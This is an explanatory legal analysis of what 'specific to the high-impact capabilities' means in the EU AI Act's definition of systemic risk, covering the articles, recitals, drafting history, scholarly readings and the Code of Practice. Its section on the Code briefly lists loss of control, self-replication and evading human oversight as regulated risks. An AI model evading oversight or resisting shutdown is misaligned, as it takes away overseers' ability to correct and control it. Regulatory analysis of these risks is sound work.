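# What "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

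## What does the definition say, and what depends on it?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them cover AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and are stricter for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk, from minimal risk up to practices that the Act prohibits. Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, on which companies build AI systems. Providers of some of these models have extra duties because the Act treats the models as carrying "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines. The hardest words in that definition are "specific to", which tie the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

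The European Commission publishes the official definitions in *Article 3*, a page of its online AI Act Service Desk. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. A model that only translates would not be general enough, however well it translates. The definition applies whether the provider sells access to the model or offers it as a free download. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. Article 3(3) defines the provider as the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge.

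The usual reason for singling out models with systemic risk is that they could do significant harm without close regulation, so they need stricter controls. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, gives this reason in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The structure of the industry adds to the concern because a great many products can be built on one model, and the companies that make them can rarely fix a fault in the model itself.

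### The two linked definitions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Despite the word "impact", the definition doesn't mention harm, list dangerous skills or set a fixed level of ability. A model could have high-impact capabilities because it is excellent at mathematics and languages. The definition compares models with each other, so the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. A model that only equals the leaders still meets it. The word "recorded" suggests test results, though the Act doesn't specify who records them. It is also unclear from the definition whether a model must equal the leaders in everything or only in some respects.

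Article 3(65) builds on this comparison and adds further conditions. Under one of them, the specificity requirement, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This ties the risk to what models can do, so a risk that arises from something else, such as a data centre's electricity use, does not obviously meet the requirement. The phrase refers to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a class, not those of the particular model under review. It leaves open whether the risk must be one that weaker models do not pose at all, or whether a looser connection is enough.

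The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can be "due to their reach", where "their" most naturally refers to the models. It can also come from "negative effects", whether they have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health and society as a whole. The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that the harm need not have happened yet. The definition refers to the market because one aim of the Act is to improve the working of the EU's internal market. Reach appears only in this part of the definition, so a very widely used model may easily satisfy the impact condition while the specificity requirement remains an open question.

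The definition ends with the clause "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider of the model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. For example, a flaw in one model can affect thousands of applications that share it. The clause could describe the risk as a whole or only the "negative effects" mentioned just before it. On the second reading, a risk that qualifies through reach would not need to meet this condition. The difference matters little in practice, because a model with wide reach will usually spread its faults widely too.

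A risk counts as systemic only if it meets every part of the definition. For a leading model with many users, market impact and propagation will often be easy to show, so the remaining question is whether the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities.

Article 3(2) defines risk, for the whole Act, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and "the severity of that harm". The Act gives no formula for combining them. Engineers often multiply the two, so that a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an accident that kills 10,000 people equals the certainty of one death a year, but Article 3(2) does not oblige the Commission or a provider to treat those as equal. The definition does imply that a risk comes in degrees. When Article 3(2) is read into Article 3(65), the thing that must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities is a probability of harm together with its severity. A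 type of event, such as "a biological attack", is not by itself a risk in the Act's sense, and two models can both make such an attack possible and still pose risks of very different size. This gives some support to readings based on how much the most advanced models add to a risk, although it does not exclude a stricter reading.

### Where the definitions take effect

The definition matters first for classification. Under Article 51, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model enters the stricter category by either of two routes. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). The second is a Commission decision that the model has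 "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to that standard. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive here.

Neither route requires anyone to identify a particular systemic risk beforehand. Article 51 relies on the comparison of capabilities in Article 3(64), so a model can enter the category before anybody has shown that it endangers the public. If the Commission uses the second route to designate a model for its "impact", although its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, it is unclear how a risk from that model could be "specific to" capabilities it lacks. The plural "models" in Article 3(65) might resolve this by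 allowing the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the class as a whole, but the text does not make this explicit.

The definition of systemic risk starts to matter in the procedure under Article 52. Providers must notify the Commission of models that meet the capability condition. According to the consultancy EY (2025), a provider may argue when it notifies that its model, despite its high capabilities, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides whether the provider has substantiated its arguments. It can also designate a model on its own initiative when it learns of one that the provider should have notified. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A stricter specificity requirement gives a provider more scope to argue against systemic risk under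 Article 52, because it could try to show that weaker models equally pose every danger its own model does.

For providers whose models remain classified as having systemic risk, the definition's main practical effect is to determine which risks they must assess and mitigate under Article 55. They have to commit staff and testing to reducing those risks. Article 55 creates no duty to address risks that fall outside the definition, though other laws may still apply.

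Some risks are close to that boundary. A model might help a malicious person develop a biological weapon, but weaker models or an ordinary internet search might supply some of the same help. A model might produce realistic sexualised images of a real person without that person's consent, but simpler image generators may also do this. A widely used chatbot might give wrong answers to factual questions. Each error would be minor, so any large harm would come mainly from the number of people who rely on the chatbot.

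### Which texts carry legal force

The kinds of text relevant to these cases differ in legal weight. The articles of the Act carry the most. They bind both providers and the Commission, and a document with less legal weight cannot remove a condition they contain.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended some of the AI Act's articles in the summer of 2026. In Article 3, it only rewrote the definition of "safety component" in point (14) and added two points on small and mid-sized companies. The definitions at issue here, in Articles 3(2), 3(63), 3(64) and 3(65), therefore read as they did in 2024, as do Articles 51, 52, 55 and 101. The European Commission's copy of Article 51, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no amendment and still has the figure of 10^25. The lack of change does not imply approval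 of any one reading of "specific to", because the amending law was mostly about high-risk AI systems, their deadlines and their supervision.

It did, however, change the law around one of the borderline cases. From 2 December 2026, new prohibitions in Article 5 will cover AI systems that generate sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on marketing also applies to systems not intended for that purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Because these rules cover systems and Article 55 covers models, they leave open whether such images also count as a systemic risk.

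Recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, have less legal authority than the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives the usual position that a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. Recital 110 (as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as examples of systemic risk. Weaker models can also produce false content, so the last example is evidence against reading a very strict specificity requirement into Article 3(65). It is quite good evidence because the same legislature wrote both texts. Still, a recital cannot override the words "specific to" in the article.

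The next source is the Commission's Guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 18 July 2025. They are not binding, but they show providers how the authority in charge of enforcement understands the Act. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur makes the same point about the Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

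The Code of Practice, which DLA Piper dates to 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Providers can use it to show that they meet their duties, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. According to recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, such codes "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so a provider who follows the Code does not automatically count as compliant with the Act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of whether the code is adequate. It can no longer approve the Code by a binding implementing act. A list of risks in the Code is therefore weak evidence of what Article 3(65) means, though it is useful evidence of accepted practice.

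The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over the meaning of all these provisions. If its interpretation of "specific to" is narrower or broader than the one in the Guidelines and the Code, the Court's interpretation prevails.

### What a wrong reading can cost

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce it against providers. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that, in the consolidated text, Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, follows the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since that day the Commission has been able to demand information, seek access to a model for evaluation and require measures against risks. It can also ask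 a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these matters, exercises these powers in practice.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and before imposing a fine it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. In setting the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

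The specificity requirement matters most when a provider is accused of breaching the Act's substantive duties. Suppose a provider leaves sexualised images out of its risk assessment because weaker models produce them too. That omission breaches Article 55 only if Article 3(65) covers such risks. If it does, the dispute moves to whether the provider's reading was careless or a reasonable view of an unclear text. Other grounds for a fine depend much less on the definition. For example, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a report on the technology news site The Next Web, notes that a provider can be fined solely for failing to answer a request for information. The report adds that the powers cover OpenAI and Anthropic and apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

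The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues rather than formal proceedings. In these dialogues, which it has held since 2025, it discusses with providers how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission expects to continue and perhaps intensify them, keeping the formal powers for cases that the talks do not resolve.

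## What can "specific to" mean?

A provider that leaves a danger out of its risk assessment because weaker models share it has to defend a particular reading of "specific to". In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks". They set out three readings of "specific to", which differ in how much the risk from weaker models matters, and do not claim that the list is complete.

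### The readings as conditions

Let R(F) be the risk of a certain kind from one of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, and let R(W) be the risk of the same kind from a weaker model. Neither the Act nor the article by Hacker and colleagues uses this notation. The notation represents risk as a single number, which Article 3(2) allows but does not require.

On the exclusive reading, R(F) must be above zero and R(W) must be zero for every weaker model. A whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism, therefore counts only if it exists solely because of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues observe that older models already pose these categories of risk, so the exclusive reading could exclude many of them from the definition.

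The risk-increase reading requires R(F) to be significantly greater than R(W), but R(W) can be well above zero. In Hacker and colleagues' example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, older and newer models may both help an attacker, and the risk is systemic if the newer ones help significantly more. If R(F) and R(W) are roughly equal, the risk does not count as systemic, even if both are high.

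On the presence reading, a risk qualifies if R(F) is above zero and the risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, whatever the value of R(W). Producing text or images would be such a capability, so false statements by chatbots and large-scale discrimination could both qualify.

Another possibility is the causal reading, on which a risk qualifies if a model's particularly high capabilities produce it. This reading comes from a recital, not from Hacker and colleagues. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". That sentence is meant to justify how the Act classifies models, and the recital doesn't present it as an explanation of "specific to", but it does suggest the causal reading. One test is to imagine the same model with lower capabilities but the same users, price and safeguards. If the risk would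 be smaller, the high capabilities contribute to it.

The causal and risk-increase readings can give different results because a real weaker model usually differs from an advanced one in more than capability. Suppose an advanced model does more harm than a weaker one only because ten times as many people use it. R(F) then exceeds R(W), but the advanced model's capabilities did not cause the difference unless they attracted the users. Conversely, an advanced model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests may pose less risk than a weaker model that refuses none, even though the advanced model's capabilities would be very dangerous if the refusals failed. A simple comparison of R(F) with R(W) would exclude that risk, but the causal reading would include it.

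### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weaker model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from this catastrophe, its probability multiplied by its severity, is 0.1 units a year. With one of the most advanced models, the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm rises to 1 unit a year. Suppose also that the weaker model causes 1,000 minor incidents a year, each doing 0.1 units of harm, and that the advanced model causes 1,200. The expected harm from these incidents rises from 100 to 120 units a year.

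| Reading | Condition | Rare catastrophe (0.1 to 1) | Common harm (100 to 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | R(F) > 0 and R(W) = 0 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Risk-increase, as a ratio | R(F) is at least twice R(W) | Admitted: 10 times | Excluded: 1.2 times |
| Risk-increase, as a difference | R(F) is at least 10 units above R(W) | Excluded: 0.9 units more | Admitted: 20 units more |
| Presence | R(F) > 0, from a capability the most advanced models have | Admitted | Admitted |
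| Causal | Particularly high capabilities produce the risk | Admitted if they explain the rise | Admitted if they explain the rise |

Neither risk qualifies under the exclusive reading, because the weaker model already poses some of each, but both qualify under the presence reading. Under the risk-increase reading, the answer depends on whether the increase is measured proportionally or in absolute terms, which neither the Act nor Hacker and colleagues specify. The risk of catastrophe has grown far more proportionally, while the common harm has grown far more in absolute terms. The numbers and thresholds in the table are arbitrary. Both risks would qualify if a regulator required a risk to meet only one of the two thresholds, and neither would if it had to meet both.

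Hacker and colleagues use language that fits both measures. They require a "significant marginal risk increase", which sounds like a difference, and they exclude risks that are "(roughly) the same" across models, which is closer to a ratio. Many people would call 100 and 120 roughly the same, although the extra 20 units are more than twenty times the increase for the catastrophe.

The ratio seems the better measure of specificity because it shows how distinctive a risk is. The definition separately requires a significant impact on the Union market, which deals with the risk's size, so measuring specificity by absolute size would largely repeat that condition. The ratio would treat a tenfold increase in a negligible risk as specific, but the impact condition can exclude such cases.

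Expected harm is also only one way to combine probability and severity, since Article 3(2) gives no formula for doing so. The Commission could give extra weight to a severe and irreversible event, and the 0.9 units would then count for more. All the figures also depend on which weaker model or other source of help is used as the baseline for R(W).

If the common harm qualifies, it is unclear whether the provider's duties cover all 120 units or only the 20 that the advanced model adds. In practice, a provider can rarely tell which incidents belong to the 20, and most measures against the harm would reduce all of it.

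### The wording

When the Court of Justice interprets a provision, it considers the wording, the context and the purpose of the law, and it may use the drafting history as support.

The best argument for the exclusive reading is that, in ordinary English, something is specific to a group if it occurs only in that group. Smoking makes lung cancer many times more likely, but doctors do not call lung cancer specific to smokers, because people who have never smoked also get it. By this usage, a danger that older models already pose is not specific to the newest ones, however much it has grown.

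Article 3(2) weakens that argument, because it makes risk a matter of degree. Non-smokers also get lung cancer, but a smoker's higher chance of getting it is specific to smokers. Likewise, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of harm can be specific to the most advanced models, even if weaker models create a 1 in 100,000 chance. Taken literally, however, this reasoning makes any difference in risk enough, even an expected harm of 101 instead of 100. The risk-increase reading avoids that result by requiring a *significant* increase, but Article 3(65) uses "significant" only for the impact on the market, not in the specificity requirement.

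"Specific" can also mean just "particular". Under Article 52(2), a provider may rely on the "specific characteristics" of its own model, and it surely does not have to show that no other model has them. This is only modest evidence for a looser reading of "specific to", because that phrase links one thing to another and "specific characteristics" does not.

The definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*, whereas Hacker and colleagues mostly discuss whether it is specific to the most advanced *models*. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it could for a model that is well behind the leaders in general and equals them in virology. If that model poses a biological risk, the risk may be specific to a capability at the level of the most advanced models, even on the exclusive reading. A provider of a leading model then could not show that a risk fails the specificity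 requirement merely by pointing to a weaker competitor that poses the same risk. The provider would have to show that the competitor poses it with capabilities below that level.

Whether a risk counts as specific also depends on how broadly one describes it. Almost every model poses the risk of "assisting a cyberattack", but far fewer pose the risk of "finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a power grid's control software without expert help". If the description is narrow enough, R(W) falls to zero and the risk counts as specific even under the exclusive reading. Article 3(65) does not specify how detailed the description should be, so a provider who prefers the exclusive reading has a reason to describe risks broadly, while the Commission has a reason to describe them narrowly.

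The Act's official language versions are equally authentic, and the Court compares them when their meanings diverge. An argument based on what "specific to" suggests in English therefore has to hold in the French, German, Italian and Spanish texts as well.

### The recitals and the neighbouring articles

Hacker and colleagues' main contextual support is recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. The sentence goes back to the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a negotiating text of 6 December 2023, where systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". A quantity that increases with capability normally exists at lower levels of capability too, so the sentence counts against the exclusive reading. Systemic risk could instead begin with the most advanced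 models and keep growing as they improve, but most readers would not take that from the sentence.

The same sentence gives less support to the risk-increase reading than Hacker and colleagues suggest. It describes how systemic risks vary but doesn't set a minimum increase that a risk must show to count. It also mentions reach alongside capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, assumes that systemic risks increase with reach and considers model bias as one risk that wide use creates. If the sentence were evidence that a risk must increase with capability to meet the specificity requirement, it would also be evidence that the risk must increase with reach, and nobody reads the requirement as a test of reach.

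Recital 110's examples, which include false and discriminatory content, are stronger evidence against the exclusive reading. The draft of 6 December had a long list that included harmful bias, disinformation, harm to privacy, help with cyberattacks, and the ways in which barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "can be lowered". Lowering a barrier is a matter of degree, and older models may already have lowered this one a little. If a category of risk is excluded as soon as any weaker model poses some of it, most of the list is excluded. A few entries might still count, such as models that copy themselves or train other models, but only until weaker models could do the same.

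This does not quite rule out the exclusive reading, because the recital describes what systemic risks *could* include, so its list can be read as candidates that must still satisfy Article 3(65). But then the legislature would have chosen mostly candidates that fail, which is an odd way to illustrate a definition. The presence, causal and risk-increase readings avoid this problem, though under the last two some of the examples would qualify only for certain models or in certain forms.

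Article 52(2) supports the same reading, because it lets a provider escape the stricter category only "exceptionally". If a provider could escape it just by pointing to older models with the same categories of risk, the exception could become the usual outcome.

Recital 111 fits the causal reading best, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. The premise is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and the conclusion is that a model with such capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks. High capabilities could be necessary for systemic risks without always producing them. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model should enter the stricter category only if it also poses a systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65), and they give the example of a leading model with near-perfect safeguards. The recital is more naturally read as a presumption,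 which the provider can try to rebut under Article 52.

Under the rest of the recital's sentence, a model should also be considered to present systemic risks if it has a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". If reach is an alternative to high capabilities, then systemic risks do not always result from high capabilities, which contradicts how the sentence begins. The drafting history probably explains this wording.

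### How the phrase entered the Act

The words "specific to" appeared late in the negotiations. On 24 October 2023, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met for the fourth trilogue but did not agree on foundation models, as general-purpose models were then often called. The Council's rotating Presidency, then held by Spain, consulted the member states between 9 and 23 November (Council of the EU, 2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Presidency's approach.

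The phrase appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which the Presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. This draft defined a systemic risk as one that was "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and could have a serious negative impact on products, capital, services and society. It already defined high-impact capabilities as the Act does now. A model could enter the stricter category through those capabilities or, separately, through its reach, which the draft presumed for any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. So from the start, a model could be classified for its reach even though the definition of systemic risk referred only to capabilities. The Presidency's covering note describes the two thresholds and the planned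 duties but does not explain "specific to".

The European Commission's text of 6 December kept the phrase and rewrote nearly everything after it. It removed reach as a separate ground for classification and made it part of the definition of systemic risk. The new definition used "and" to join a significant impact on the internal market due to reach with actual or foreseeable negative effects. The text also lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The Commission's power to designate models still referred to capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although the removal of the reach ground meant that point (b) was now the designation power itself. *Article 52a* (2024), a copy of the classification rule that the ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, refers only to point (a), so the reference had evidently been corrected. The reach alternative in recital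 111 looks like another remnant of the November draft, although none of these documents confirms it.

The parties reached political agreement at the last trilogue, held from 6 to 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on that provisional agreement, describes systemic risk as a new risk category. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that models above the compute threshold would automatically count as "systemic". Neither account identifies a dispute over "specific to". In January the negotiators aligned the recitals with the agreed articles. The Presidency then presented the result in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January. The note states that classification "will initially depend on the capability"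 and that the Commission must adapt the compute threshold to keep up with the most advanced models, but it does not explain "specific to".

The definition changed again before it was adopted. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the impact on the market can be due to reach "or" to negative effects, whereas the December draft required both. The negotiators thus moved reach, widened the impact condition and changed the list of protected interests, but left the specificity requirement unchanged. Everyone may have understood it in the same way, or nobody may have had time to discuss it. Given the hurried timetable, the second explanation is at least as likely.

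Nothing in this history states what the phrase means, but the Commission's December text put the definition only a few lines from the draft recital, which included bias and disinformation among its examples. The Commission apparently saw no conflict between the two, though they obviously conflict on the exclusive reading.

### Why Hacker and colleagues choose the risk-increase reading

The Act's first recital, as the Council of the EU reproduced it in January 2024, combines the aims of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. Protection favours a broad reading, since a person harmed by an advanced model is no better off because a weaker one might have done the same. But the Act reserves its heaviest duties for a small group of models, which needs a justification. If every common failing counted as a systemic risk, the provider of a leading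 model would have to assess errors that its competitors' weaker models make just as often, while those competitors would not. The Act's purposes therefore favour a reading between the exclusive and presence readings, and the risk-increase and causal readings both fit that description.

Hacker and colleagues call the link between systemic risk and high-impact capabilities a "conceptual error", because smaller and older models can also do widespread harm. They think the Act should define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which providers have extra duties. Lawmakers could choose those providers by training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Such limits would spare small companies and make enforcement easier, without implying that only the most advanced models are dangerous.

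That preference makes their conclusion about the existing text more credible, since they are arguing for a narrower reading than the one they would like. They reject the presence reading mainly because Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities with benchmark results and large amounts of training compute. Those measures would make little sense if producing any text or image were enough. They add that the Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly and that the Commission assumes, in paragraphs 34–35 of its Guidelines, that generic abilities do not count. They reject the exclusive reading on the basis of Article 3(2) and recital 110. They conclude that the remaining reading, the risk-increase reading, "prevails".

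Hacker and colleagues argue by elimination, but their list of options leaves out the causal reading, under which a risk qualifies when advanced capabilities produce it, with no numerical comparison. Article 51 shows that the capability must be advanced, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk must be significantly greater than the risk from weaker models. Everything they write about Article 51 is therefore consistent with the causal reading.

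Their appeal to the Code and the Guidelines is even weaker. These later, non-binding texts show only how the Commission and the Code's drafters understood the definition, and that understanding may be wrong.

Hacker and colleagues introduce this reading as a matter of the "very concrete and specific way" in which a risk unfolds, but then measure it by probability and severity. An advanced model might enable a new method of fraud without increasing the number of victims, or it might make an old method far more successful. If the test is how the risk unfolds, the new method would count and the old one perhaps would not. If the test is probability and severity, the old method would count and the new one perhaps would not.

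Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, identifies a related ambiguity in Article 3(65): terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" can confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" most naturally describes the source, but the risk-increase reading uses the extent of the risk as the test. A large increase in risk is often good evidence that advanced capabilities are responsible, but it is not the same as their being responsible.

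Climate harm shows the difference. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a model's environmental effects qualify as a systemic risk because the most advanced models use disproportionately more energy and water. R(F) is greater than R(W) here, but the harm comes from running large computers, and it would be the same if the training run had failed and produced a useless model. Comparing only the levels of risk ignores the word "capabilities" in Article 3(65). The risk-increase reading fits the text better if the increase must come at least partly from what the model can do, which brings it close to the causal reading.

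Other lawyers may well weigh these points differently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The commentary starts with Chapter V, which includes Article 55, and its contributors aim to give the best arguments for competing interpretations. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". His description fits "specific to" well, though the announcement does not discuss Article 3(65).

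### Systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty

All these readings assume that someone can say something useful about R(F). Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts this in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). He argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a substitute for knowledge that lawmakers lacked about general-purpose models. In his view, the category mainly reflects that the effects of these models are hard to foresee, even though it looks like a measured level of danger.

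The Council of the EU's November 2023 draft gives his argument some support that he does not mention. It separately defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, "as outputs may not be known and understood" when its provider developed and released it. This definition made ignorance about a model an express reason to regulate it more strictly. The Commission's December text omitted that definition. Recital 111 keeps a milder form of the idea, that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

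Carey pays little attention to the words "specific to". He paraphrases the definition as covering risks "linked to" high-impact capabilities, which is looser than the text. He calls the definition of those capabilities "recursive", since they are "those that are higher than what they are now". This is slightly inaccurate, because a model that only matches the most advanced models also qualifies. He also writes that one can identify the capabilities only after a model reaches the market or developers work with it. Recital 111 is less absolute, and providers test many capabilities before release. Still, he is right on the wider point that a definition that compares models with each other does not specify which harms the law is meant to prevent.

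If Carey is right, the lack of an agreed meaning for "specific to" is one example of how the legislature left the content of systemic risk open, leaving it to be defined by the Code of Practice and providers. He expects this to favour risks that can be measured technically over harm to fundamental rights. The danger is greatest on the risk-increase reading, because that reading requires risk estimates for two models instead of one. A provider can test how often each model gives usable instructions for an attack, but it is much harder to estimate how much each one weakens public trust in elections. A provider might be tempted to treat a missing estimate as proof that R(F) and R(W) are equal.

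Carey offers a diagnosis of the law more than a rule for applying it, and uncertainty cannot replace the conditions in Article 3(65). Under Article 3(2), a provider's uncertainty about what a model might do is not itself a risk, but it does affect how much to trust a comparison between models. A weaker model that millions of people have used for two years has a record of failures, whereas R(F) for a new model is based largely on tests before release. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 to an estimated 1 in 10,000. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would erase the increase or make it a hundredfold.

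## How have the Commission and the Code of Practice applied the requirement?

Providers of models with systemic risk have had to assess those risks since August 2025, so the Commission appointed independent experts to turn "specific to" into instructions that companies could follow in the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, names Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as the chairs of the working groups on systemic risk. The experts' text cannot change the Act, but it is the most detailed attempt so far to apply the definition.

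### Appendix 1, step by step

Appendix 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists five types of risk, matching the interests that Article 3(65) protects: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples range from major accidents to discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. Almost any serious harm that a model might do would fit one of the five types, so this first part of the appendix excludes very little.

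The exclusions come from Appendix 1.2.1, which lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. For specificity, the drafters repeated the Act's words and added references to Articles 3(64) and 3(65). A provider that is unsure whether a risk is specific when weaker models also pose it therefore has to go back to the Act. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in the light of Articles 3(2) and 3(65) in cases of doubt.

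The Code does settle a smaller ambiguity about what the Act's words on propagation refer to. It applies them to the market impact, whatever causes that impact.

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics". A risk has more of the nature of a systemic risk if it:

- increases with model capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier of those capabilities;
- increases with reach;
- can materialise quickly;
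- can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- is hard or impossible to reverse; or
- can do disproportionate harm through a small number of people or events.

The appendix does not specify how many of these a risk needs or how much each one counts.

In the entry on capabilities, the drafters list growth with capability as a feature that only contributes, which suggests that they did not equate it with specificity. If a risk had to grow with capability to be specific to high-impact capabilities, the entry would add nothing to the essential characteristic. This is some evidence against the risk-increase reading, though not strong, because checklists often contain redundant entries.

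Appendix 1.3.1 then lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. Some are rare and alarming, such as the ability to self-replicate, evade human oversight or automate AI research, but many weaker models have others, such as handling both text and images or using software tools. So a capability on the list is not necessarily a high-impact capability. This weakens Hacker and colleagues' argument that the Code describes the relevant capabilities narrowly.

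The rest of Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk other than capabilities. They include propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias or inventing facts) and circumstances such as the number of users or how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards. The specificity requirement mentions only capabilities, so these other sources can help explain how a risk arises but cannot satisfy the requirement by themselves.

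Appendix 1.4 ends the sequence with four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
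- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Every signatory must treat all four as systemic risks of its model, even if it thinks the model is harmless in one of these areas. It can still find, after analysis, that the risk is acceptable. The drafters thus answered the specificity question for whole categories of risk instead of leaving it to each provider. That approach fits the plural "models" in Article 3(65), but not the exclusive reading, because older models already pose some risk in most of these categories.

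The descriptions of three of the four risks also contain a comparison. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The entry on manipulation includes significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion and deception. The entry on loss of control contains no comparison. In the other three, the Code therefore supplies the qualifier that the risk-increase reading needs and the Act's specificity requirement lacks, but it does not name a baseline. A barrier could be lower than it was without any AI or lower than it was with last year's models, and those are very different tests. A smaller increase might also count, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list.

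### Taking discrimination through Measure 2.1

The four specified risks are a minimum, and Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks in three steps. Large-scale discrimination is a good test of these steps because the drafters list it as an example but did not make it a specified risk. For example, a provider might be about to release one of the most advanced models, which software companies will build into products that rank job applicants.

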